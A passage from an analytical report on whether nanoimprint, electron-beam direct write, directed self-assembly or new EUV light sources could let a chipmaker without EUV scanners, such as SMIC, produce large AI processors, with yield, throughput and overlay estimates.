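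DNP seems to be planning for a small market. It aims to start mass production in 2027 and to sell templates worth 4 billion yen, about €22 million, in fiscal 2030, according to Bits&Chips' *DNP unveils 10 nm nanoimprint template for next gen chip production*. If each template lasts 50 wafers, the factory in the example would use 48,000 templates a year. If that factory accounted for all of DNP's target sales, each template would cost only about €460. The target makes more sense if templates last much longer, or if few chipmakers use them for many layers.

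### Particles and broken templates

Particle contamination is a plausible reason for the gap between Canon's figure and its customers'. Kioxia reported at the 2025 SPIE conference that particles on the wafer can permanently damage a template on contact and sharply raise running costs. A related study by Kioxia and Canon traced the damage to shear forces and found that stiff particles did more harm. A thicker film of resist beneath the pattern gave some protection, but it also makes etching harder to control.

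Resnick gives a target of one added particle per 2,500 wafers and reports that several of Canon's imprint stations now meet it. This target covers only particles from the tool, but wafers in a factory also arrive with particles from earlier etching, deposition and polishing. Toshihiro Ifuku of Canon said in 2024 that most of the defects in one of the company's evaluations had been on the wafers before they entered the tool, so cleaning could remove them. A template can break if it hits one of those particles, so a chipmaker would have to clean its wafers far more carefully than light-based printing requires.

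### Defects on a large processor

Iwaki told SPIE's 2025 conference that the biggest problem was the high number of defects, both random and repeated from chip to chip (Hogan, 2025, *Other lithography approaches offer alternatives*). Memory chips can switch in spare circuits to replace defective ones, but a single defect can make a logic circuit fail.

Canon's own data give a sense of the random part. Over five months, it made 32 measurements on a test pattern with a half-pitch between 20 and 30 nanometres. The worst reading was 0.030 defects per cm², which Resnick says is low enough for mass-producing flash memory. By the yield formula from earlier, a single layer with that many fatal defects would ruin 23% of full-field processors. Ten such layers would have a total of 0.3 fatal defects per cm², and only about one full-field processor in thirteen would work.

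This estimate is pessimistic because it uses the worst reading and counts every defect as fatal. But a factory that wanted to lose no more than a tenth of its full-field processors to defects in ten imprinted layers could have only about 0.0012 fatal defects per cm² per layer, about 25 times fewer than the estimate assumes.

Repeating defects hurt large chips even more. If a field holds eight phone processors, one flaw in the template spoils one chip in eight. If the field holds a single AI processor, the same flaw spoils every chip until someone replaces the template. Resnick pairs the template life of 80 lots with 0.1 added defects per cm². That averages 0.86 defects over a full field, so more than half of templates would have at least one added defect by the end of their life.

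A maker of AI processors would therefore have to retire templates much earlier than a memory maker. If damage builds up steadily and the limit is 0.01 added defects per cm², a template life of 2,000 wafers falls to 200. Canon and its customers may be using different defect limits, which would explain some of the disagreement about template life.

### Overlay is better than the critics' figure

Koch and Patel judge the overlay error to be about four times too large. That fits Canon's published specification of 4 nm or less, since the best EUV machines achieve 0.9 nm. In Resnick's newer results, Canon aligned imprints to layers from an immersion scanner with an average error of 2.4 nm in one direction and 2.2 nm in the other. This is still more than twice the EUV figure, but close to the 2.5 nm of ASML's NXT:1980Di, an older immersion scanner that some Chinese factories can still buy. ASML's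 newest immersion machines achieve about 1.5 nm. An imprint also forms a whole layer at once, which avoids the errors that build up when a layer needs several masks. On these numbers, SMIC would not obviously lose accuracy by moving a layer from an NXT:1980Di to nanoimprint, but it might if a newer scanner now prints that layer.

Average overlay has hardly improved in three years. In 2023, Resnick gave Semiconductor Engineering's *Nanoimprint Finally Finds Its Footing* a figure of 2.3 nm for aligning to another tool's layers. Errors at individual points can also be much larger than the averages suggest. Canon's best wafer had an overlay of 2.2 nm by the usual statistical measure, yet one point was off by 6.3 nm. If the errors followed a normal distribution, an error that large would almost never occur. Sreenivasan's rule is that overlay should stay below a quarter of the half-pitch, or 4.5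 nm for wiring at a 36 nm pitch.

Part of the problem is the machine's design. It has one wafer stage and reads marks only at the corners of each field while it prints. ASML's scanners have a second stage, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another, and they read about ten times as many marks. Koch and Patel think Canon could fix this, though perhaps only with major changes to the machine.

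### Printing, yield and volume

Nanoimprint nearly passes the printing test. Its resolution is high enough, and its overlay on Canon's wafers is near that of the NXT:1980Di. But much of the published work concerns test patterns, memory layers and optical parts, which are easier to print than a full set of logic layers. In *Nanoimprint lithography for scalable electronic and photonic nanomanufacturing*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) still consider overlay and defect density obstacles in advanced logic, and expect nanoimprint to complement projection lithography there.

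Nanoimprint lithography causes too many defects to make large processors at acceptable yields. Canon's defect figures are low enough for memory chips, but a full-field logic chip with ten imprinted layers would need much lower ones.

Whether a nanoimprint factory could reach volume depends on its supply of good templates, not on tool speed. The example factory needs about 11 imprint cells running constantly, or four four-cell systems if a quarter of their time goes to maintenance. Canon has said it wants to sell 10 to 20 units a year within a few years (van Gerven, 2025, *Nanoimprint lithography won’t compete with EUV anytime soon*). If each template lasts 50 wafers, the factory would probably run out of inspection capacity first.

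However, a sanctioned chipmaker could start by imprinting one layer instead of ten, choosing the wiring layer that now takes four immersion exposures. The example factory would then use 400 templates a month, even if each lasted only 50 wafers. Competing on yield would also be easier, because the imprint would only have to cause fewer fatal defects than the multipatterning steps it replaced. SMIC does not publish how many fatal defects those steps cause, so outsiders cannot rule this use out.

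Nanoimprint's prospects in leading-edge logic would improve if a customer printing ordinary production wafers found that each template lasted for 500 of them before reaching a defect limit strict enough for logic, such as 0.01 added defects per cm². Using nanoimprint on ten layers would also require random defects to fall to about 0.001 per cm² per layer. An average overlay error of 2.4 nm might be enough if there were no outliers, but matching EUV would require about 1 nm.

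The most direct test would be to make a large processor with one critical layer imprinted on half the wafers and multipatterned on the rest. If the imprinted wafers yielded at least as many working chips, nanoimprint would improve on what SMIC can do now, even if the templates wore out quickly.

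## Can electron beams write chips directly, without a mask?

Makers of photomasks and nanoimprint templates already draw their patterns with electron beams. Electron-beam direct write uses the same kind of beam to draw the pattern on the wafer. The machine steers the beam across the resist and switches it on and off according to a data file, so the chipmaker needs neither a mask nor a template. Nothing touches the wafer, which avoids nanoimprint's problem with particles and worn templates. But the machine has to draw every feature on every wafer, which is extremely slow.

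Resolution is much less of a problem. Electrons behave as waves, and at 50 kilovolts, a common accelerating voltage, their wavelength is about 0.005 nm. That is some 2,500 times shorter than the wavelength of EUV light, so diffraction hardly matters. In practice, the width of the beam, the scattering of electrons and the chemistry of the resist limit how fine the pattern can be. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Innovative Photoresist Chemistry Brings Angstrom-Scale Patterning Within Reach* reports isolated lines 3 nm wide, written by electron beam. This shows how fine the method can go, though isolated lines are easier to write than the dense wiring of a chip.

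### How long one layer takes

Resist changes only after it has received a certain electric charge per unit area, the dose. The beam current is the charge that the machine delivers each second. So

write time = dose × exposed area / beam current

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². If the pattern covers half of it and the resist needs 100 microcoulombs (µC) per cm², exposing one layer on one wafer takes about 35 millicoulombs of charge. A beam of 1 microampere (µA) would need 35,000 seconds, or nearly ten hours, to deliver that. To write ten wafers an hour, the machine would need about 100 µA.

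Laboratory machines are far below either figure. *Dispersive Microwave Sensing for Quantum Computing with Floating Electrons* (2026) reports writing small devices with a beam of about 1 nanoampere (nA), a thousandth of a microampere, at a dose of 230 µC/cm². At those settings, the example wafer would take more than two and a half years to write.

The formula is also optimistic for some designs. Many machines run at a steady current and divert the electrons they don't need, so the unexposed half of the wafer takes as long as the exposed half. Such a machine would need about 2 milliamperes (mA) for 100 wafers an hour at the same dose. *Electron multibeam technology for mask and wafer writing* (Platzgummer, Klein and Loeschner, 2013) gives a consistent figure of more than 2 mA for the same speed.

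IMS Nanofabrication of Austria chose to build mask writers instead of machines that write chips directly, because a beam current of 1 µA is enough to write a mask in ten hours. That mask can print more than 100,000 wafers, which spreads the writing time to about a third of a second per wafer.

### Why engineers can't just raise the current

Electrons repel each other, so the more of them travel down the same column of lenses, the more the beam blurs. Splitting the beam into many smaller ones doesn't remove this problem if they all share a column. IMS's early multi-beam column had a blur of about 5 nm (one standard deviation) and printed lines at a half-pitch of 24 nm. That is fine enough for a mask, whose pattern a scanner shrinks fourfold, but too coarse for directly writing SMIC's tightest wiring, which has a half-pitch of about 16 nm.

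A more sensitive resist would need less charge, but fewer electrons would then land on each feature, and random variation in their number would be proportionally larger. For an average of N electrons, the typical variation is 1/√N of that average. *Multiple Columns for High Throughput Complementary E-Beam Lithography (CEBL)* applies this to square features and sets a target of less than 3% variation. At 20 µC/cm², a 16 nm square receives about 320 electrons, and its dose varies by 5.6%. At 100 µC/cm², it receives about 1,600, and the variation falls to 2.5%. Even that leaves some bad features on a large chip. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about twenty in every ten billion squares would get a dose at least 15% too high or too low.

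To keep the variation constant, the dose must quadruple each time the feature's width halves. Better resist chemistry can't remove this requirement, so writing a given area takes longer as chips get denser.

Electrons also scatter, some sideways in the resist and others back out of the silicon, and expose areas that should stay blank. Engineers call this the proximity effect. Hougs, Knudsen and colleagues (2025), in *Measurements, simulations, and models of the point-spread function of electron-beam lithography*, measured it with a 150 kV machine on silicon. The long-range scattering had a characteristic radius of about 60 micrometres, enough to span nearly 1,900 wires at a 32 nm pitch. Software can compensate by adjusting the dose from place to place, but it needs an accurate model of the scattering. Hougs and colleagues found that the most common model was wrong by a factor of up to 10,000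 at intermediate distances.

A higher voltage and a thinner resist keep the beam narrower as it passes through the resist, according to *Quantitative Fabrication-Error Reduction in Optomechanical Crystal using Proximity Error Correction* (2026). However, faster electrons leave less of their energy in the resist. Liu and colleagues note that the required dose rises roughly in proportion to the voltage between 5 and 30 kV.

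Most of the remaining energy ends up as heat in the wafer. Writing the example layer at 50 kV delivers about 1,800 joules, enough to warm an uncooled wafer by roughly 20 °C. Each degree of warming stretches a 26 mm field of silicon by nearly 70 nm, and the layer has to align to within a nanometre or two. The heat is easy to remove over ten hours, but a machine writing ten wafers an hour would have only six minutes to remove it.

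The data rate is another limit. If the machine needs one bit for each 5 nm square, one layer on one wafer takes about 2.8 million billion bits, and writing ten wafers an hour would require nearly 8 terabits per second. *Multibeam mask writer MBM-1000* (Matsumoto, Inoue and colleagues, 2018) describes a mask writer that handled 300 gigabits per second, about 26 times less. This limit looks easier to overcome than the others, since a machine with a separate column for each field would need only about 100 gigabits per second per column. Finer control of the dose would raise these rates because it would require several bits per square.

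### Many beams and many columns

IMS's design spreads the beam from one electron source to a width of about 25 mm. The beam hits a plate with 512 rows of 512 tiny holes, which divide it into 262,144 smaller beams. Each has its own deflector, which can steer it into a plate further down so that it never reaches the mask. The undeflected beams pass through lenses that shrink the whole array 200-fold. The machine writes each spot with up to 16 different beams, so it can tolerate as many as 100 failed beams.

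This is an efficient way to draw complicated shapes, but all the beams together carry only about 1 µA. The advertised number of beams is therefore a poor guide to how fast a machine could write wafers.

Raising the total current much further requires separate columns. In 2012, Liu and colleagues at the Californian toolmaker Multibeam proposed placing 88 small columns above one wafer. Each column would have its own source, lenses and control electronics, and would write an area about the size of a scanner field. At 25 nA per column, the array would deliver 2.2 µA.

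According to Platzgummer and colleagues, to reach production speeds toolmakers would have to shrink columns that each deliver a few microamperes so that 50 to 100 fit above a wafer, for a total of about 200 µA, and then run 10 to 20 such machines side by side. Mapper, a Dutch company that later went bankrupt, was aiming for about 170 µA per machine, from 13,200 microcolumns with 49 beams each. In 2013 all these groups were still working on a first column of 1 to 4 µA.

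### What current machines achieve

Electron-beam machines that write masks have improved. IMS's latest has 590,000 beams and writes EUV masks for 2 nm-class chips more than ten times faster than older single-beam machines, according to *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026). Its Japanese rival, NuFlare Technology (NFT), began selling the MBM-4000 in 2025. That machine has 500,000 beams and places features to within 1.1 nm, according to NFT's *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'* (2026).

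Neither company's machine would make a good wafer writer. A mask starts out blank, so the machine doesn't have to align the pattern to layers distorted by earlier processing, as it would on a wafer. Speed is the larger problem. A 2022 NuFlare model with a beam current of 2.1 µA takes 8.7 hours to write 135 cm² at 150 µC/cm². At that rate, a whole wafer would take about 45 hours. This is roughly three times what the formula predicts for a fully exposed wafer, so real machines spend much of their time on things other than delivering the dose.

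Multibeam sells machines that write on wafers. Its new MBX has about 18 columns and a resolution of 30 nm or somewhat better, according to LaPedus, in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*. That is only a little finer than the 38 nm an immersion scanner prints in one exposure. LaPedus puts its productivity at ten times that of single-beam machines, while Multibeam (2025) claimed more than 100 times for its earlier platform. The two figures may rest on different baselines, and the company's product page, *MBX-300*, gives no wafers-per-hour figure to resolve the difference. If each column carried the 25 nA planned in 2012, the example layer would take about 22 hours.

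Multibeam lists its markets as advanced packaging, photonics, quantum devices and compound semiconductors, and isn't aiming at leading-edge logic. Other developers seem to have made the same choice. At SPIE's 2026 conference on novel patterning, all five papers in the multi-beam session were about mask writers, and the proceedings list no paper on multi-beam direct write for logic.

There is little public evidence from China. Zhejiang University announced an electron-beam writer in 2025, but it appears to be a single-beam research machine, and no Chinese group seems to have published throughput figures for a multi-beam wafer writer. *High-Throughput Diffuse Electron Projection Lithography*, by Wu, Li and colleagues at Peking University, describes a different approach. A soft stamp prints a layer of gold nanoparticles onto the resist as a mask, and scattered electrons flood the wafer through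 it. The source emits more than 600 mA, hundreds of times what a fast direct-write machine would need. Producing a large current is evidently easier than keeping it in fine beams that a machine can steer or switch separately. The Peking University method doesn't control beams this way, so it needs a mask. The stamps shown in the paper have repeating circles 240 nm or more across, far coarser than the features of an advanced chip.

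A team at the SLAC laboratory in California also projects electrons through a mask. Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing advertises resolution and throughput comparable to EUV's at a tenth of the cost. If the team demonstrated that on full wafers, the arithmetic here would no longer apply, because a mask lets the machine expose a whole area at once.

### How many machines an AI-chip line would need

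A modest line might process 40,000 wafers a year, enough for the earlier example's million full-field processors at a yield of 42%. In this example, the line uses direct write for ten critical layers, with half of each layer's area exposed at 100 µC/cm², and each machine writes for 7,000 hours a year, or 80% of the time. Loading and aligning a wafer adds two minutes per layer, as Liu and colleagues assumed.

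| Machine | Current | Time per layer, per wafer | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 columns at 25 nA | 0.45 µA | 22 hours | about 1,250 |
| One early IMS-type column | 1 µA | 10 hours | about 560 |
| 88 columns at 25 nA (Liu and colleagues' design) | 2.2 µA | 4.5 hours | about 260 |
| Machine with 100 times the current of the IMS-type column | 100 µA | 8 minutes | 8 |
| Column array that Platzgummer and colleagues outlined | 200 µA | 5 minutes | 5 |

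Nobody has shown either of the last two machines working. The other rows are best cases, because they assume that the columns could print the pattern at all and that no current is wasted. For an IMS-type column, which diverts unwanted electrons, the number would be about 1,100. By comparison, a few years ago Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development* reported about 50 IMS multi-beam machines in use worldwide.

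Exposing less of the wafer would help more than any plausible improvement in resist. A resist that needed half the dose would roughly halve the first three numbers, but the dose to a 16 nm square would then vary by 3.5%, above Liu and colleagues' limit. If the beams wrote only the cuts across lines that a scanner had already printed, they might expose only 3% of the wafer. Liu and colleagues expected their 88-column design to process about 2.5 wafers an hour this way, so the line would need about 23 machines.

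The most useful number to watch is the current a machine delivers to the wafer at production resolution. An increase from 1 µA to 3 µA would change little. At around 100 µA, with an overlay of about 2 nm, direct write would become a serious option for a line of this size.

### Where direct write already works

Electron beams are the standard way to make advanced masks, so a chipmaker cut off from EUV still relies on mask writers. Writing directly on wafers suits designs that change often and are made in small volumes. Vistec (2026), a German maker of electron-beam tools, sells them for compound semiconductors, photonics and research. The American chipmaker SkyWater has a Multibeam system, which Business Wire describes as a tool for early prototypes and rapid production. Because it uses no mask, the machine can also write a different pattern on every chip, such as an identifier that makes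 counterfeits easier to spot.

A sanctioned state could use direct write in much the same way for processors. A 1 µA machine that could print the features would need about four days to write ten layers on one test wafer, and the designers could then revise the chip without ordering new masks. The same machine would need about seven months to write a thousand working full-field processors. A thousand may be enough for a specialised system, but large AI training clusters use tens of thousands or more.

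## Can self-assembly or mixed methods extend older scanners?

A chipmaker that owns immersion scanners can use them for coarse patterns and make the fine ones with another tool, such as a self-organising polymer, an electron beam or a stamp. SMIC's tightest wiring layer probably takes four exposures, one to make the lines by SAQP and three to cut them. A second method is useful if it removes some of these exposures or leaves fewer defects than they do.

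### Polymers that form stripes

Directed self-assembly (DSA) uses molecules made of two plastics joined end to end, usually polystyrene and PMMA (acrylic). The two halves repel each other, like oil and vinegar, but the bond between them stops them drifting apart. When the chipmaker heats a thin film of these molecules, matching halves gather and the film settles into alternating stripes.

The length of the molecules sets the spacing of the stripes, called the pitch. *High-resolution chemical patterns from negative tone resists* reports a pitch of 38.2 nm for molecules of 74,800 grams per mole and 24.2 nm for molecules of 34,000 grams per mole. This pair of plastics can't go much finer, because the two halves of the molecule mix below a pitch of about 24 nm. Whether they separate depends on the product χN, where χ measures how strongly the halves repel each other and N is the number of units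 in the chain. Shorter chains have a lower N, so chemists are developing "high-χ" pairs, which repel each other strongly enough to separate even in shorter chains.

Without guidance, the stripes curl like a fingerprint. Chipmakers straighten them with a coarser printed guide, which can be a trench or a chemical pattern on a flat surface. A review from a memory research institute in Beijing, *Review of Directed Self-Assembly Material, Processing, and Application in Advanced Lithography* (2025), describes a common chemical version:

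1. The scanner prints stripes in resist on top of a polystyrene film less than 10 nm thick. An oxygen plasma etches away the film between the stripes.
2. The chipmaker strips the resist and fills the gaps with a neutral coating that attracts both plastics equally.
3. The chipmaker adds the two-part molecules and heats the wafer. Polystyrene halves settle on the polystyrene stripes, and the other molecules line up in the spaces between.
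4. A plasma removes the PMMA. The remaining polystyrene lines act as a stencil for etching.

In 2012 the Belgian research centre imec used an immersion scanner to print a guide at an 84 nm pitch, and a polymer then formed lines at a 28 nm pitch, according to *World's first 300mm-fab compatible directed self-assembly process line* (2012). The guide's pitch has to be a whole multiple of the polymer's, in this case three. An immersion scanner can print an 84 nm pitch in one exposure, since its limit is 76 nm. The polymer also filled in a 200 nm gap in the guide.

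By the same arithmetic, SMIC could make its 32.5 nm wiring from a 97.5 nm guide. The 24 nm pitch in SMIC's patent would be harder. A guide three times as coarse would have a 72 nm pitch, which is slightly too fine for one exposure. The guide would instead need a 96 nm pitch, with four lines for each printed stripe.

### Defects, roughness and placement

DSA's main weakness is defects. One example is a dislocation, where a line stops and its neighbours shift to fill the space. Later etching can't repair this. Degans (2015), in *Breakthrough results on directed self-assembly reported*, wrote that imec and its partners had reduced defects to nearly single-digit values. Ten years later, the Beijing review still gives about 10 defects per cm², while the industry requires less than 1.

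Large AI processors can tolerate far fewer defects. If every defect were fatal, a density of 1 per cm² would leave about one working full-field chip in 5,000. To lose no more than a tenth of those chips to one self-assembled layer, the factory would have to keep fatal defects in that layer to about 0.012 per cm².

Hogan reports that Florian Gstrein of Intel was much more favourable at SPIE's 2025 conference, where he said that defects were "not a concern". He and the Beijing reviewers probably had different processes in mind. Intel uses EUV to print a guide stripe for every line, which leaves the molecules little room to misalign. Van Bel, Verstraete and colleagues (2024), in *Rectification of extreme ultraviolet lithography patterns by directed self-assembly*, also found that dislocations were not a major concern with EUV guides at a 28 nm pitch. Their main defects were clusters and bridges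 between lines. When the guide is printed by immersion lithography and is three times as coarse, two of every three lines have no stripe beneath them. Gstrein's statement is therefore weak evidence about the process that a country without EUV would use.

Results for roughness are better. According to the Beijing review, DSA cut the variation in line width from 2.71 to 1.40 nm on Intel's EUV lines at a 24 nm pitch. Placing holes accurately is harder. In 2025 Tokyo Electron started from a guide at a 150 nm pitch and made holes at a 50 nm pitch, nine for each hole in the guide, with a placement error of 3.2 nm. If the scanner added an independent overlay error of 2.5 nm, the total would be about 4.1 nm.

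Much of the recent work repairs EUV patterns instead of replacing EUV. Rama Puligadda of Brewer Science, which makes materials for chipmakers, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Directed Self-Assembly Gets Another Look* that DSA was returning to straighten EUV's lines, not to multiply the pitch. Lee and colleagues note that Intel obtained smoother lines at a 26 nm pitch with half the EUV dose. Gstrein's simulations showed a yield gain of about 10%, also for an EUV process. imec's 2025 talk, *Enabling chemically amplified resists towards tight pitch EUV patterning by directed self-assembly*, covered the repair of lines at a 24 nm pitch, and imec returned to that pitch in 2026, according to its *SPIE Advanced Lithography + Patterning*. This work helps companies that already have EUV machines and does little for SMIC.

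Another drawback of DSA for logic is that one polymer makes stripes of one pitch, while a logic layer often mixes narrow signal wires with wider power rails and areas with looser spacing. Transistor fins are a better target because they are so regular. The Beijing review cites experiments in which fins made by DSA at a 27 nm pitch performed about as well electrically as fins made by SAQP, and DSA took fewer masks and lithography steps.

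On a wiring layer like SMIC's, however, SAQP already makes the lines from a single mask. DSA could replace the two rounds of coating and etching that follow, but the chipmaker would still need three of the four exposures to cut the lines.

### Leaving the cuts to another tool

In 2010 Yan Borodovsky of Intel proposed complementary lithography, in which optical scanners print the lines and another method makes the cuts. Lam, Liu and Prescop argued for making the cuts with electron beams in *E-beam Direct Write (EBDW) as Complementary Lithography*. Their company, Multibeam, was developing a machine for the purpose. They pointed out that cuts and connecting holes typically cover only about 5% of a layer. For wiring at a 40 nm pitch, an electron beam would eliminate the four cut masks needed in an all-optical process.

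The optical alternative has since improved. A Nikon roadmap that Lam and colleagues cite forecast eight cut masks at a 22 nm pitch. By chentfred's count, the method in SMIC's patent needs no more than four at a 24 nm pitch, because it uses different materials for alternate lines. Electron beams would therefore save fewer masks than their supporters once expected.

*Analysis of multi-e-beam lithography for cutting layers at 7-nm node* (Zhao, Wei and Ye, 2016) estimated that immersion scanners would need two or three exposures to cut a 7 nm-class layer. It calculated that electron beams would cost less per wafer if a machine could resolve a 32 nm half-pitch, keep overlay error below 2.8 nm and process 5 to 10 wafers an hour.

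### The electron-beam calculation for cuts

The earlier example of direct write exposed half the wafer at 100 µC/cm², which took about 35 millicoulombs and, for ten wafers an hour, a beam current of 100 µA. If the beam writes only the cuts, 5% of the area, the requirement falls tenfold:

charge = 707 cm² × 0.05 × 100 µC/cm² ≈ 3.5 millicoulombs

current = 3.5 millicoulombs / 360 seconds ≈ 10 µA

Cuts are also larger than the lines, which reduces random errors. A 32 nm square cut receives about 6,400 electrons at this dose, and that number varies by about 1.3%, half as much as for a 16 nm square. A chipmaker could therefore probably halve the dose, and a current of 5 µA would be enough. Less charge would produce less heat, but an uncooled wafer would still warm by about 2 °C, which would stretch a 26 mm field by about 140 nm. The machine would have to remove the heat or correct for the stretching.

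Only a machine that skips the empty areas gets the full benefit, so IMS's design would not help here. Lam and colleagues proposed a shaped beam that jumps from one cut to the next. It also handles much less data, because it needs only a position and a dose for each cut.

But the beam would have to jump very fast. At 5% density, a wafer has about 3.5 trillion cuts of this size. If 88 columns shared them and the machine wrote ten wafers an hour, each column would have about 9 nanoseconds per cut, including the time to move the beam and let it settle. At the 25 nA per column that Multibeam planned in 2012, the exposure alone would take 41 nanoseconds. If moving the beam took another 41 nanoseconds, the writing time would double.

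Not counting the time for these jumps, the 88-column design would take about 29 minutes per wafer, including loading. The earlier production line, which processes 40,000 wafers a year with ten critical layers each, would then need about 27 machines instead of 260. With a current of 10 µA per machine, it would need eight machines.

Those machines would save little scanner time. Three cut exposures on each of ten layers come to 1.2 million exposures a year. One of ASML's latest immersion scanners, at 6,000 wafers a day, could do them in 200 days. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) cites an estimate that China has about 350 immersion scanners. The writer is a pseudonymous lithography engineer who opposes tighter controls on these scanners, but China could spare one even if it had far fewer.

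The stronger argument for electron-beam cuts is yield. Writing all of a layer's cuts in one electron-beam pass would replace three exposures, which would eliminate twenty passes over ten layers. Using the earlier illustrative figure of 0.01 fatal defects per cm² per step, that could raise the yield of full-field processors from 8% to 42%, if each electron-beam pass were as clean as each exposure it replaced.

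### Getting the cuts onto the right lines

At a 32 nm pitch, electron-beam or imprinted cuts have to meet the same 8 nm tolerance as DUV cuts. Making alternate lines from different materials loosens the tolerance, but the chipmaker then has to cut each set of lines separately. An electron-beam process could therefore use one pass at the 8 nm tolerance or two passes at a looser one. Using two passes would save only one of the three cut exposures.

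The second tool also has to match the scanner's distortions. Every exposure tool shifts parts of its pattern by a few nanometres in a characteristic way. Engineers can match two scanners of the same model fairly closely, but an electron-beam or imprint machine distorts the pattern differently. Engineers have to keep measuring and correcting the differences across the wafer as both machines drift.

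One-directional layouts are a smaller obstacle. In these layouts, all the wires on a layer run in the same direction at a fixed pitch, and the next layer's wires run across them. SAQP already pushes designers towards such layouts, so a chipmaker that relies on it would have little to change. The layouts don't necessarily waste space either. According to Lam and colleagues, TSMC reported in 2010 that designing the gate layer this way had made its 65 nm logic 15% smaller.

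### Imprinting the cuts

Nanoimprint could make the cuts instead. The template would be easier to write and inspect because it would carry openings about 32 nm across, rather than the 16 nm lines needed for the whole wiring pattern. Canon's four-cell system handles 100 wafers an hour, so one system could imprint all ten cut layers of the example line in about 4,000 hours a year.

Canon's average overlay of 2.4 nm on top of an immersion layer is within Zhao and colleagues' limit of 2.8 nm, but the outliers are more worrying. The worst point on Canon's best wafer was off by 6.3 nm, which would leave only 1.7 nm of the 8 nm tolerance for other errors. Alternate materials would leave ample room, but the layer would then need two imprints.

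Defects could cancel the benefit. If each of the three cut exposures adds 0.01 fatal defects per cm², a single imprint must add fewer than 0.03 to improve yield. Canon's worst reading on its test pattern was 0.030, and at that level imprint might do no better than the exposures it replaced. A missing opening in the template would also leave the same two pieces of wire joined in every field. At 50 wafers per template, the production line would use 8,000 templates a year.

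### Comparing the mixtures with DUV alone

The table compares the methods for one wiring layer at a pitch of about 32 nm. It assumes that a single electron-beam or imprint pass can make all the cuts.

| Method | DUV masks | Change in steps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV alone | 4 | None | Errors and defects build up over four exposures |
| DSA lines, DUV cuts | 4 | Polymer coating and heating replace two rounds of coating and etching | Dislocated or bridged lines |
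| SAQP lines, electron-beam cuts | 1 | One slow writing pass replaces three exposures | Too little beam current, slow jumps between cuts |
| SAQP lines, imprinted cuts | 1, plus a template | One imprint replaces three exposures | Particles, repeating defects, overlay outliers |

For a state that already owns immersion scanners, DUV alone looks like the best choice for most layers. Among the mixed methods, using electron beams to make cuts on one or two layers looks the most plausible. The state can make up for slow electron-beam machines by buying more of them, but buying more imprint machines would not reduce defects on the wafers. The resolution needed for cuts is also within reach. LaPedus reports that Multibeam's new MBX resolves about 30 nm, which is too coarse for SMIC's finest lines but close to the size of a cut.

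A trial on one layer would be affordable but bring only a modest gain. If an 18-column machine like the MBX carried 25 nA per column and could align well enough, the example line would need about 13 such machines. Assuming the same illustrative defect figures, replacing three exposures with one pass would yield about 19% more working full-field processors. A factory with spare capacity could match that gain by starting 19% more wafers.

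That modest gain helps explain why no manufacturer is publicly known to use complementary electron-beam lithography for volume logic. Intel patented suitable layouts in *Unidirectional metal on layer with ebeam* (Nelson, Borodovsky and Phillips, 2018), but companies with EUV can make the cuts in one exposure. SMIC, which lacks EUV, has managed with extra DUV masks. Toolmakers therefore had few likely customers, and Multibeam now advertises 200 nm-wide lines for connecting chips inside a package.

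DSA doesn't appear to have reached volume production of logic chips either. A decade after its popularity peaked in 2012, Semiconductor Engineering reported that chipmakers were not yet using it in production. Sony has described a production-grade image sensor made with DSA, but the known work on logic is still research, such as a paper on transistor contacts that SPIE lists for 2026.

A servicing ban like the one in the MATCH Act would also threaten each of these mixed methods, because immersion scanners still have to print the lines or the guide pattern. Electron-beam or imprint machines would reduce the scanners' workload but could not keep a factory running once the scanners failed.

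## Would a new light source get round ASML?

The mixed methods all depend on ASML's immersion scanners. If a sanctioned state built its own machine using EUV or an even shorter wavelength, it could make its finest layers without those scanners and avoid most multipatterning. Recent announcements from China and the United States mostly concern one part of such a machine, the light source.

### Making light from tin

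No ordinary lamp or laser is bright enough at 13.5 nm to print wafers, so ASML makes the light with a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin, each about 25 micrometres across, through a vacuum at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into plasma. The laser strips up to 13 electrons from each tin atom, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, and the plasma radiates over a broad range of wavelengths that includes EUV. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and sends it to the rest of the machine.

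At 50,000 a second, the droplets are only 1.4 mm apart, and the laser has to hit each one twice. Tin also spatters the collector, the mirror closest to the plasma, and makes it less reflective. heise online's *EUV Lithography* gives this contamination as one reason EUV took so long to reach production. Flattening the droplets first reduced the spatter.

### Why power sets throughput

Resist needs a certain dose of light, whatever the source. The throughput of ASML's NXE:3800E, 220 wafers an hour, is based on a dose of 30 millijoules per cm², as van Gerven notes. At that dose, a whole wafer needs about 21 joules. The machine has 16 seconds for each wafer, so the resist receives an average of 1.3 W.

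The source has to produce several hundred times as much. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography tools* (Hummler, 2024) puts this machine's source at more than 500 W, and TechSpot gives 600 W for ASML's latest production models. Even good EUV mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, which bounces off roughly ten mirrors and a reflective mask before it reaches the wafer. After eleven reflections, about 2% is left, or 12 W out of 600 W. The rest of the gap comes from other losses and the time the machine spends moving between fields and swapping wafers.

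With the same optics and resist, doubling the light source's power halves the exposure time. ASML's machines went from 125 wafers an hour with a 250 W source in 2018 to about 220 with a 600 W source. ASML expects 330 with 1,000 W by 2030. Throughput has grown more slowly than power, partly because moving the wafers takes time too.

ASML has already run a 1,000 W source, using twice as many droplets and a third laser pulse for each, and heise online reports that ASML sees a clear path to 1,500 W. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*, concludes that if power isn't ASML's limit, rivals have to be cheaper or more efficient. That holds for companies hoping to sell to TSMC or Intel, but not for China, which can't buy ASML's source.

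### Other ways to make 13.5 nm light

A discharge-plasma source also uses tin, but heats it mostly with electricity. A laser vaporises a little tin between two electrodes, and a high-voltage discharge turns the vapour into plasma. This avoids the stream of droplets and the enormous laser that ASML uses. TrendForce's *Decoding China’s Lithography Push to Challenge ASML* (2025) reports a rumour, based on pictures posted on X, that Huawei was testing such a source at its site in Dongguan.

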